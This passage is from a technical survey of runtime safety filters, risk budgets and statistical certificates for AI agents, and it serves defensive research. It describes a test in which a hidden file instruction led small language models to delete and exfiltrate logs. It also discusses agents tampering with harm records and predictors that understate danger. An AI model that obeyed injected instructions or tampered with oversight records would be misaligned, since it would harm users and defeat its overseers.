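| no intervention | 987 | 13 | 0 | 667 |
| halt if the agent tries to send | 887 | 2 | 111 | 222 |
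| redact whenever the agent tries to send | 995 | 5 | 0 | 250 |
| halt as soon as the agent reaches Holding | 800 | 0 | 200 | 200 |

Halting in Holding has the lowest cost, because even constant redaction has a risk of 0.025 there, above the threshold of 0.02. If a leak cost 35, the threshold would be 0.029 and replacing "send" with "redact" would have the lowest cost, at 175. Similarly, in ProbGuard's tests on household robots, halting prevented the most harm, but re-prompting saved far more of the tasks.

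### Shields

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea of a shield for a learning agent. Its version is purely logical, with no probabilities. One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. After any switch, the valve must keep its new setting for three seconds.

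A program treats this as a game between the controller and the tank, in which the tank can behave in any way the model allows. It finds the states from which the controller can always avoid a violation, and the shield permits only actions certain to lead to those states. The shield blocks the valve from opening when the level is above 93, because 2 litres per second for three seconds could add 6 litres. It also opens the valve when the level falls to about 4.

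Between those levels the agent is free to learn how to save energy. The filter blocks an action only if it could lead to a violation that no later choice is sure to prevent. Alshiekh and colleagues call this "minimum interference", and control engineers call such a filter least restrictive. The guarantee holds for any learning algorithm, but only while the tank behaves as modelled, so it would no longer hold if a pipe burst.

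A shield can be placed before the agent, where it supplies a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the agent, where it replaces unsafe choices. In the second case, the agent needs no information about the shield. But it may never learn to avoid the unsafe actions, so Alshiekh and colleagues say the shield has to stay on after training.

When chance can always cause harm, a logical shield blocks nearly everything. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore compare each action with the safest one available. For a number δ between 0 and 1, their shield allows an action if

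δ × (lowest achievable risk after the action) ≤ (lowest achievable risk after the safest action).

In Holding, these lowest risks are 0.1 for sending and 0.025 for redacting. The shield blocks sending when δ = 0.5 and allows it when δ is 0.25 or less. It always allows the safest action, so the agent always has something it can do. In Pac-Man and a simulated warehouse, shielded agents broke the safety rules less often and learned in far fewer episodes.

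But a relative rule does not cap the risk. If the safest action has a risk of 0.5, the shield with δ = 0.5 allows an action that is certain to cause harm. The same shield blocks an action with a risk of one in a million if the safest action has no risk.

### An allowance that renews itself

An absolute limit seems to solve this, but it has a trap of its own. Suppose a robot walks down a corridor with 20 doors. Going through any door has a 5% chance of causing harm, and the robot can stop safely at any point. A filter allows every action whose lowest achievable risk is at most 5%. At the first door that figure is exactly 5%, since the robot could stop straight afterwards, so the filter lets it through. At the second door the figure is 5% again. After 20 doors the chance of harm is

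1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64.

Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, prove that the risk can be no higher than this. If a filter allows only actions whose lowest achievable risk is at most λ, the risk over n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. The proof assumes that the agent starts in a safe enough state and that the filter always leaves it at least one action. Looking further ahead doesn't improve the bound. In the corridor, even a filter that looks ahead without limit computes 5% at every door, because the calculation assumes that the robot will be careful from then on.

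Tallying the risk taken so far in a single run isn't enough to enforce a limit. Suppose a fair coin sends an agent to room A or room B, and the limit is 0.5. Each room has a harmless action and an action that always causes harm. An agent that would take the harmful action in only one room has a risk of 0.5 and meets the limit, while one that would take it in both has a risk of 1. A shield that watches the agent in room A has no information about what it would have done in B. Blocking the harmful action may interfere with an agent that meets the limit, but allowing it in both rooms fails to enforce the limit. Heck and colleagues use an example like this to prove that no shield can enforce a limit strictly between 0 and 1 in every system and also leave every compliant agent alone.

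Someone therefore has to decide in advance where the agent may take risks. Heck and colleagues use a program that decides this from logs of the agent's behaviour. It adds permissions one at a time and keeps each one only if the worst behaviour the shield would then allow stays within the limit. The program may update the shield only between runs, because during a run it could permit the harmful action in whichever room the agent entered, and the total risk would again be 1.

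They tested this on a simulated delivery drone that ignored safety and had a risk of 0.24 without a shield. Each cell gives the remaining risk and the share of the drone's chosen actions that the shield allowed:

| Limit | Shield that allows no added risk | Shield with a fixed allowance per step | Shield built from logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0, 21% | 0.001, 21% | 0.010, 22% |
| 0.05 | 0, 21% | 0.001, 21% | 0.050, 26% |
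| 0.2 | 0, 21% | 0.240, 100% | 0.200, 66% |

The fixed allowance either was almost as strict as allowing no risk or had no effect, and at the loosest setting the risk exceeded the limit. The shield built from logs allowed risk up to the full limit each time, but at the two stricter limits this gave the drone very little extra freedom.

### Carrying a risk budget

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent decide where to take its risks. They add a number q to the state, the risk the agent may still run from there. It starts at the limit for the whole run. Whenever the agent acts, it must also name a budget for each state it might land in, under two conditions:

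- the average of the new budgets, weighted by the chance of landing in each state, is at most q
- no state's budget is below the lowest risk achievable from that state.

An unsafe state has a lowest risk of 1, so its budget must be 1. The average budget never rises, and every run that ends in harm ends with a budget of 1. The probability of harm therefore can't exceed the starting budget.

In the corridor, a robot with a risk budget of 5% uses it all up at the first door and then has to stop. If each door carried a risk of 0.25%, the robot could go through 20 doors, for a total risk of 4.9%. In the two-room example, the agent has to divide its budget before the coin lands. It can set aside 1 for A and 0 for B, or the reverse, but not 1 for both.

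In the office example, a limit on total risk can forbid an action at first and allow it later in the same state. With a limit of 0.01 for the whole request, the risk budget after reading the public file can be 0 in Done and 0.05 in Holding. Sending has a risk of 0.1, so the agent has to redact. If the redaction fails and returns the agent to Holding, the budget there can be as high as 0.15, so the agent may send. The total risk is still only 0.2 × (0.02 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.008, because just 4% of requests come back to Holding. A company that never wants to permit an action with a 10% risk needs a separate cap on the risk of each action.

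In simulated tasks, including a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 states and a limit of 0.01, the shielded agent stayed within its limit during and after training. It learned more slowly than an unshielded agent but earned much more reward than two standard methods that learn to trade reward against risk. The method needs a model of everything that affects safety. It also needs upper bounds on the lowest achievable risks. Ordinary value iteration approaches these risks from below, so it could underestimate them and allow actions that are too risky.

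*ProSh* (2025) tracks a similar budget without a model, but its guarantee is approximate and applies to a discounted cost. *RECREG* (2026) uses a simpler scheme, which requires a fallback policy that meets the limit by itself. Each step has its own allowance, and the allowances add up to at most the limit. For a limit of 5%, they could be 2.5%, 1.25%, 0.625% and so on. With this schedule, an agent that needs to take its one serious risk at step 10 will have almost no allowance for it, even if it has taken no risks before.

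### Intervening changes the risk

Once a filter starts to intervene, the agent no longer follows the policy that produced the risk figures. Suppose the office's limit is 0.03 per action. While the agent tosses a coin in Holding, the risks of sending (0.1) and redacting (0.033) are both above the limit, so a filter using these figures blocks both. If the filter blocked only sending, the risk of redacting would fall to 0.025 and the filter could allow it. But a filter that halts the agent in Holding would never collect the data needed to discover this.

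Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore train their safety critic on what the agent and its recovery policy do together. They also change the records from which the agent learns its task. When the recovery policy replaces the agent's proposed action with another, they record the result as if the proposed action had produced it. Otherwise the agent would never learn what happens when it proposes something risky, and might go on proposing it.

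Removing the filter causes the opposite error. Scarbro and colleagues suggest that a shield used in training can be discarded once the agent has learned the best policy. That is safe only if the agent has learned to avoid the blocked actions, which it may not have done if the shield replaced its unsafe choices without signalling the change to it.

### When the agent misjudges its own state

So far we have assumed that the filter receives the agent's true state. Scarbro and colleagues use a small simulated robot to represent an aircraft that follows the centre line of a taxiway by camera. A neural network sorts each image into one of 15 states, which combine five positions with three headings. If the network mistakes the left side of the taxiway for the right, an otherwise perfect filter will approve a turn off the edge.

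They address this with conformal prediction, which replaces the single estimate with a set of possible states. In its simplest form, engineers take images with known states that the network hasn't trained on, and record the probability it gave the true state in each. They pick a cutoff that about 95% of these probabilities exceed. For a new image, the set contains every state whose probability is above the cutoff, and it should include the true state about 95% of the time.

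The shield then allows an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set. If the aircraft could be in the centre or slightly to the left, going straight may be acceptable in both. If it could be at the far left or the far right, there may be no action that is acceptable in both, in which case the shield allows none.

With 95% sets, the aircraft failed less often, by leaving the taxiway or turning too far, than with a shield that used a single estimate, and it completed more runs. With 99% and 99.5% sets, it failed even less often but got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs than with the single-estimate shield.

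The 95% applies to each image separately, so here too every new image brings another chance of error, of up to 5%. If the errors were independent, the chance that at least one set in 30 steps misses the true state would be 79%. The 95% also holds only for images like those used to choose the cutoff. The researchers took those images at random places on the taxiway, and a shielded aircraft will see a different mix of images. They leave a guarantee for the whole system to future work.

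*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) describes another approach, a shield that combines the agent's policy with noisy sensor readings to produce a safer policy instead of rejecting actions outright. Delayed observations cause a similar problem to noisy ones, because the system's state has changed by the time they arrive. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, extends logical shields to handle these delays and tests them in a driving simulator.

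### Reporting what a filter costs

Scarbro and colleagues report the probability that the aircraft fails, the probability that it gets stuck and the probability that it completes the run. For a fixed policy, the three add up to 1, so a reader can see when a low failure rate comes from an aircraft that hardly moves.

Filters that warn or redirect an agent need two more figures, for false alarms and for warnings that come too late to help. A car that takes two seconds to stop gains nothing from a warning one second before a crash, so that warning belongs with the misses. Suppose 1,000 test runs include 20 that would end in harm without the filter. A useful report might read:

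- harm prevented: 15 runs
- warning too late: 3 runs
- no warning: 2 runs
- false alarms: 60 runs, of which 40 never finished their task.

The full list shows that the same filter prevents 75% of the harm, gives 60 false warnings out of 78, and loses 4% of the harmless tasks. An advertisement could leave these figures out and truthfully claim that the filter detects 90% of dangerous runs. The testers have to count these outcomes in a simulator or in runs where the filter only records its warnings, and they should repeat the count at several thresholds.

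## Checking whether the risk figure can be trusted

Suppose a supplier says its office agent leaks on at most 0.5% of requests. The simplest check is to run the agent many times and count the leaks.

### What a clean test record allows

If the true risk per run is p, the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

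(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

After 150 clean runs, the risk could still be 2%. This bound is 3/n, where n is the number of clean runs. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, reports that 29 clean runs are needed for a bound of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. The 3/n rule slightly overstates the bound for short tests. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports no false alarms on 20 components and calculates an exact bound of 13.9%, where 3/n gives 15%. One leak in 150 runs raises the bound from 2% to 3.1%.

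To confirm the supplier's claimed risk of 0.5%, the company needs about 600 requests with no leaks. An agent whose risk is exactly 0.5% has only a 5% chance of passing this test, and one with a risk of 0.05% fails a quarter of the time. A supplier who wants to pass reliably needs an agent much safer than the claim, or a longer test that allows a few leaks.

The rule also assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose 5% of tasks always cause a leak and the rest never do. If a tester picks one task at random and runs it 300 times, there is a 95% chance of seeing no leaks, although the risk across tasks is 5%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that AI developers measured their published zero failure rates in different ways. One came from repeated runs of a single task, and another from tasks with up to 30 attempts each. Some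 reports give 0% without the number of trials or the rounding method, so the actual result could be 4 failures in 1,000, rounded to the nearest percent.

An assessor should also ask how many versions of the agent the supplier tested. A version with a 2% risk has a 4.8% chance of 150 clean runs. If the supplier tests 20 such versions and reports only the best, it has a 63% chance of reporting a clean record.

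### When harm is too rare to count

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean test record should change an assessor's mind about the harm rate. With 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench set of harmful requests, a clean result cuts the odds of a 1% rate against a 0.5% rate by a factor of nearly 14, but the odds of 0.1% against 0.05% by a factor of only 1.3. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds of one rate against another half as large if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

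A test that better distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones can provide more evidence than a longer test. Kaur imagines an attack that succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against a safe one. One failed attempt cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of 9. At a harm rate of 0.1%, it would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts to cut the odds as much. An attack that succeeds equally often against both models provides no evidence, however high its success rate.

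Testers can also start runs closer to the harm. Every leak in the office passes through Holding, where the coin-tossing agent's risk is 0.067, compared with 0.013 from the choice to read the public file, so starting in Holding produces five times as many leaks per run. The tester then multiplies the measured risk by the chance of reaching Holding, which can be estimated separately because the agent reaches Holding often enough. The test cases have to resemble those the agent would meet there by itself.

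### Calibration

A monitor estimates a different risk for each situation, so an overall count of harm can't show whether its estimates are right. The monitor is calibrated if harm follows 10% of its 10% estimates, 30% of its 30% estimates, and so on. To test this, an assessor groups runs by estimated risk and counts the harm in each group. If 200 runs had an estimate of 10% and 30 of them ended in harm, the monitor probably underestimates the risk, because a true risk of 10% would produce 30 or more harmful runs only about 2% of the time.

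This test has little power for rare harms. Among 200 runs with an estimated risk of 0.1%, probably none will end in harm. But even if their true risk were 1%, there would be a 13% chance of seeing no harm. Measuring a risk of 0.1% to within about a tenth of its value takes around 100,000 runs, enough for about 100 to end in harm.

Calibration alone is also not enough. A monitor that gives every office request the average risk is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish a dangerous request from a safe one. A monitor can also rank requests well by risk without being calibrated. Wang and colleagues describe ProbGuard's estimates as well calibrated because the risk in a difficult left turn rises when a vehicle with priority is ahead, but this shows only that the estimates move in the right direction. To check the estimates, as with counting false alarms, the assessor has to use runs in which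 the monitor only recorded its warnings.

*CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk, subtracts the calibration error from the permitted risk. It divides a total allowance δ equally among three components of risk and T future steps, so each estimate must be at most

δ/(3T) − (calibration error).

With δ = 5% and T = 10, each share is 0.17%. If the estimates could be wrong by 0.1 percentage points, the limit on each estimate falls to 0.07%. If they could be wrong by a full percentage point, no estimate is low enough, and the data needed to rule out such an error may not exist.

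### A bound for every controller behind a shield

All these tests apply to one agent, so the company has to repeat them when it changes the model. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) instead calculates a bound that covers any agent behind a given shield.

As in ProbGuard, engineers choose yes-or-no facts that define the states. The actions are types of tool call, plus a "halt" that hands control to a person. The shield lists the permitted actions in each state and always includes halt. A "row" is the set of probabilities for what happens after one action in one state. The method estimates each row from the logs, then adds a set of other probabilities that are also consistent with the data.

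The agent's choices complicate the statistics because the number of times it uses a tool can depend on the outcomes, as when it stops after the first failure. Baheri and Wei therefore fix a number n for each row before looking at the logs and use exactly the first n results. If a row has fewer than n results, they allow any probabilities over its possible outcomes.

To measure the distance between two rows, they add up the differences between their probabilities. For a row with k possible outcomes, the chance that the estimate is at least η away from the truth is at most

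(2ᵏ − 2) × e^(−nη²/2).

The factor 2ᵏ − 2 counts the groups of outcomes whose total probability the estimate could get wrong, leaving out the empty group and the group of all outcomes. With R rows, they let each one fail with probability δ/R, so that all the sets contain the true rows with probability at least 1 − δ. Solving for η gives the radius of each set:

√( (2/n) × ln( (2ᵏ − 2) × R / δ ) ).

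For n = 10,000, k = 3, R = 200 and δ = 0.05, the radius is 0.045. Moving probability from one outcome to another changes the probabilities of both, so the worst case can move half the radius, or 0.0225.

The program then runs value iteration over a fixed horizon, choosing the most dangerous permitted action and the most dangerous probabilities in every round. The result is the certificate, an upper bound on the risk. For the office, suppose the shield permits only redacting or halting in Holding, and the logs happen to match the true probabilities exactly. With the same k, R and δ, and enough steps for runs to finish, the certificate for Holding is:

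| Logged redactions | Radius | Highest chance of a leak per redaction | Certified risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.449 | 0.245 | 0.31 |
| 10,000 | 0.045 | 0.042 | 0.053 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0045 | 0.022 | 0.028 |

The true risk is 0.025. The certificate is valid in every row of the table, but with a limit of 0.05 even 10,000 redactions aren't quite enough.

The method is especially loose for rare harms. If 10,000 redactions had produced no leaks, it would still allow a 2.2% chance of a leak per redaction. A bound on leaks alone, with the same allowance for 200 rows, would be 0.08%. The bounds differ because the method's radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, while a bound based on seeing no leaks shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The method can therefore certify a very low risk only by forbidding nearly every action that could lead to harm.

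The certificate also contains two probabilities. "Risk at most 0.10 with 95% confidence" means the method gives a valid bound for at least 95% of the sets of logs it might have received. For the rest, the risk could be as high as 1. If we count those cases as certain harm, the total chance of harm is at most 0.15.

### How the certificate performed

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a grid of 49 squares where they knew the true probabilities. The agent had 16 steps to cross from one corner to the other without entering the nine unsafe squares in the middle, and its moves slipped 16% of the time. Without a shield, the worst possible controller was almost certain to enter an unsafe square.

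They set a limit of 0.10 and built 100 shields, each from a fresh set of 12,000 logged runs. The average certificate was 0.074, and the average true risk under the worst permitted controller was 0.008. The true risk was below the certificate for all 100 shields. By the counting rule, this is compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%, within the promised 5%.

This caution restricts the agent. One shield forbade half of the available moves, but would have forbidden only a quarter if the method could have used every logged result. With ten times as many logs, the shield's certificate fell from 0.072 to 0.023.

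The second test was a simulated file system. An agent had to make an authorised change to production files after obtaining confirmation. It could cause harm by changing permissions before confirmation and then writing or deleting, or by deleting files elsewhere and then sending data out. The 4,000 logged runs came from a competent agent that did neither, so the logs contained no example of harm. The table compares five shields built from them:

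| Shield | Certified risk | Risk with an adversary | Actions forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| treats the estimates as exact ("plug-in") | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| covers only the logged agent | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| forbids actions seen fewer than 10 times | none given | 0 | 80.2% |
| Bayesian | 0 | 0 | 8.3% |
| Baheri and Wei | 0 | 0 | 4.2% |

The plug-in shield gave every unseen transition a probability of zero, so it certified zero risk and blocked nothing, and an adversary caused harm every time. The second shield's certificate was correct for the agent in the logs but offered no protection against a different agent. A competent agent completed 99% of its tasks behind all five shields, so a test with only that agent would not have distinguished them.

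Baheri and Wei then tested a shield of their own, using the same shield with seven controllers. These were the scripted agent and three small Qwen2.5 language models, each at two randomness settings. Each controller ran 150 times, and in 39 of those runs a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. Without the shield, the share of unsafe runs ranged from 0% to 84.7%. With it, none of the 1,050 runs was unsafe.

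The clean record puts an upper bound of 2% on each controller's risk and 0.29% on their average. The 0.29% bound doesn't apply to any single controller, because six could be perfectly safe while the seventh was not. *R-BED* recommends measuring a control's effect by dividing the upper bound on risk with the control by the lower bound without it. Without the shield, the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, was unsafe in 31 of 150 runs at its less random setting, which gives a lower bound of about 15%. So at most about 13% of its unsafe behaviour remained with the shield (2% divided by 15%).

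With the shield at the same setting, the largest model still completed 55% of tasks, and a model with 3 billion parameters went from 3% to 39%. The smaller model tended to change permissions too early. When the shield blocked the call and prompted the model again, the model went back for the confirmation it had skipped.

The models tested are weak by late-2026 standards, and the researchers built both environments themselves. The certified risk of zero for the file system also suggests that the shield had blocked every route to harm in the model of the environment. If so, the clean runs mainly check that the software blocks what it should. The mathematics would still hold for a more capable agent, but that agent would be more likely to find a route to harm that the engineers hadn't modelled.

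### What the certificate assumes

The certificate requires the chosen facts to make the process Markov. Baheri and Wei tested this by checking whether the outcomes of an action also depend on the previous state. For example, redaction might leak more often after a failed attempt. The test found no such dependence in 160 rows of the grid or 15 rows of the file system. When they deleted the fact recording confirmation, the test detected a problem in 4 of the 7 rows it could check.

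The test can show that the chosen facts are inadequate, but it can't prove that they are adequate. It covers only situations in the logs and checks only one state back. Adding the previous action to the comparison left no row of the grid with enough data to test. If engineers add facts because of a failed test, they also need new logs for the certificate.

A small dependence on history can raise the certificate substantially. If the probabilities in a row can vary by η with the earlier history, the certificate rises by up to Tη/2 over T steps. On the grid, the average certificate of 0.074 is 0.026 below the limit of 0.10, so over 16 steps η can be at most about 0.003. Passing the grid test doesn't show that the dependence is this small, because chance alone could produce a measured difference of 0.17, about 50 times as much.

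Engineers must also list every possible outcome of each action. Listing extra outcomes only loosens the bound. On the grid, listing every state as a possible outcome of every action roughly doubled the radius. Omitting a possible outcome, such as a redaction that deletes the original record, can invalidate the certificate, no matter how many logs there are. Baheri and Wei could list the outcomes in their file system because they had written it. For commercial software, an assessor would have to check documentation, error handling and side effects.

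The environment must also respond the same way over time and to every controller. This is plausible when a file system deletes a file, but doubtful when an action requires a person's approval, because a more persuasive model may get approval more often. For the office agent, the certificate would carry over to a new model only if a separate, unchanged tool did the redacting. Finally, halting must be safe, which is not true for the household robot that leaves the stove on.

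### Correcting a learned safety filter

For systems with camera images, engineers often have a learned safety value function instead of a table of states. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, 2025) uses conformal prediction, as in the taxiway example, to bound the function's error. It compares the learned value with the margin the system actually achieves when it follows the learned safe policy.

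For example, engineers run the policy from 99 random starting states and sort the overestimates. If the 95th smallest is 2 metres, they subtract 2 metres from every new estimate. The corrected estimate won't exceed the true value in at least 95% of new cases, if those cases come from the same distribution as the original 99. The method needs at least 99 runs for a 99% guarantee and 999 for 99.9%, so rare harms are still a problem.

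The distribution changes when a filter intervenes or the road gets slippery. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, therefore adjust the correction during the run. After each step, their program compares the learned value of the action with a new estimate based on the next observation. It counts an error if the first exceeded the second by more than the current correction. It then updates

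αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ × (α − error),

where the error is 1 or 0, and a lower αₜ means a larger correction. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, an error lowers αₜ by 0.04 and a step without one raises it by 0.01. The two balance when one step in five has an error, so the long-run error rate approaches 20%.

That 20% is an upper limit on how often one learned estimate is too high compared with another, not the probability of a crash. Those errors could all occur at the most dangerous steps. The two estimates can also agree while the danger grows if the network can't detect the hazard, as with the colour camera and the overheated wax.

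In a simulated driving task, Huriot and colleagues counted a step as unsafe when the learned value function was below zero. This happened on 140 of 1,000 steps with a fixed threshold and on 20 with the adaptive filter at α = 0.1. The car reached 1.2 goals per run with the fixed threshold, 0.8 with the adaptive filter and 5.9 with no filter. The test therefore shows that the adaptive filter keeps the learned value higher, but counting collisions would be better evidence of safety.

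### When nobody knows which model is right

Baheri and Wei's certificate covers uncertainty about the probabilities in one model. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, consider uncertainty about the model itself. They start with a list of theories, each with a prior probability, and update these probabilities as data arrive. Suppose three theories remain for an action by the office agent:

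| Theory | Probability given the data | Risk it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.60 |

The average risk is 0.025, but it is far too low if C is true. Bengio and colleagues instead take the highest risk predicted by any plausible theory. They rank the theories by probability and keep each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Setting α = 0.05 keeps A and B and gives a bound of 0.05, while α = 0.01 also keeps C and raises the bound to 0.60.

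They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds at every time, as long as

α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory).

The proof resembles the one for barrier certificates. The reciprocal of the true theory's posterior probability never rises on average as data arrive. So the chance that this reciprocal ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ, and the true theory probably stays on the list.

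The condition on α is strict. For 95% confidence with α = 0.01, the true theory must have had a prior probability above 0.2. With a million equally likely theories, α has to be below 0.00000005, so a theory stays on the list until the data have made it extremely improbable. For independent data, a second result bounds the risk using the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted risk, here C. This bound is valid after enough data, but the theorem doesn't specify how much.

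Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated game with ten actions and up to 1,024 theories about their rewards. If a reward was too high, the game "exploded" and the agent died. With a very low α, the filter rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, the agent often died. With intermediate values, the filter performed about as well as one that used the average risk, and sometimes worse. Even when the filter knew the true probabilities, the agent often died with a limit of 0.1 per action, because taking a 0.1 risk 25 times gives a 93% chance of death.

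The method needs information about harm, and an agent might tamper with the records. The theories "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" predict the same data until the recording fails, so data from before the failure can't distinguish them. With a small enough α, both probably stay on the list. If the true theory counts tampering as harm, the filter can then block the first attempt to tamper.

To use the risk figure in practice, someone would still have to include a true or nearly true theory among those considered, compute the probabilities, and allow for errors in that computation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) later proposed a predictor called "Scientist AI" that weighs many explanations of the data instead of committing to one. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train such a system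 without rewarding it for the consequences of its predictions. The system withholds an answer if the predicted odds of harm are too much higher when it answers than when it stays silent.

They argue that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that systematically understates danger. The 2024 bound does not rule out such a predictor, and a filter is useless if its risk estimates are strategically low. But the guarantee is relative to what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the available data, so even an honest predictor can miss a hazard if the data contain no sign of it.

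### Combining figures from several layers

A system may have several safeguards, each with its own figure. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose three layers for agents such as care robots. The first checks the plan against the user's wishes and the rules, the second checks whether current conditions allow it, and the third controls the robot's movements. The system counts as safe only if all three work.

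If the layers work with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the chance that all of them work is at least

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2,

however their failures are related. Bensalem and colleagues use 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, which gives 0.77. If the failures were independent, the result would be the product, 0.787. They also assume that the later layers work better on plans that have passed the earlier ones, with probabilities of 0.94 and 0.96, which gives 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.857.

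All these inputs are assumptions. Bensalem and colleagues chose the first three with published results for other systems in mind and the last two as plausible improvements. They say the results are not certificates ready for use. The same robot has a risk of up to 23% by the first calculation and 14% by the last, and the difference comes entirely from two assumed numbers.

One of their formulas is also wrong as a lower bound, so an assessor can safely use the first formula but not this one. It adds the chance that each pair of layers fails together but doesn't subtract the chance that all three do. With their figures it gives 0.830, which is higher than the 0.826 from their exact calculation.

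The effect of shared failures depends on how the layers work together. If every layer must work, failures that coincide make the system safer than the product of the layers' success rates implies, because fewer runs fail in total. If one safeguard backs up another, coinciding failures make the system less safe, as with the two detectors that miss the same personal data. Such overlap is more likely when both safeguards use the same language model.

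If each of three figures has 95% confidence, the confidence that all three are valid can be as low as 85%. To keep 95% overall, each needs about 98.3%, which raises the number of failure-free runs needed for a 1% bound from 299 to 408 per layer.
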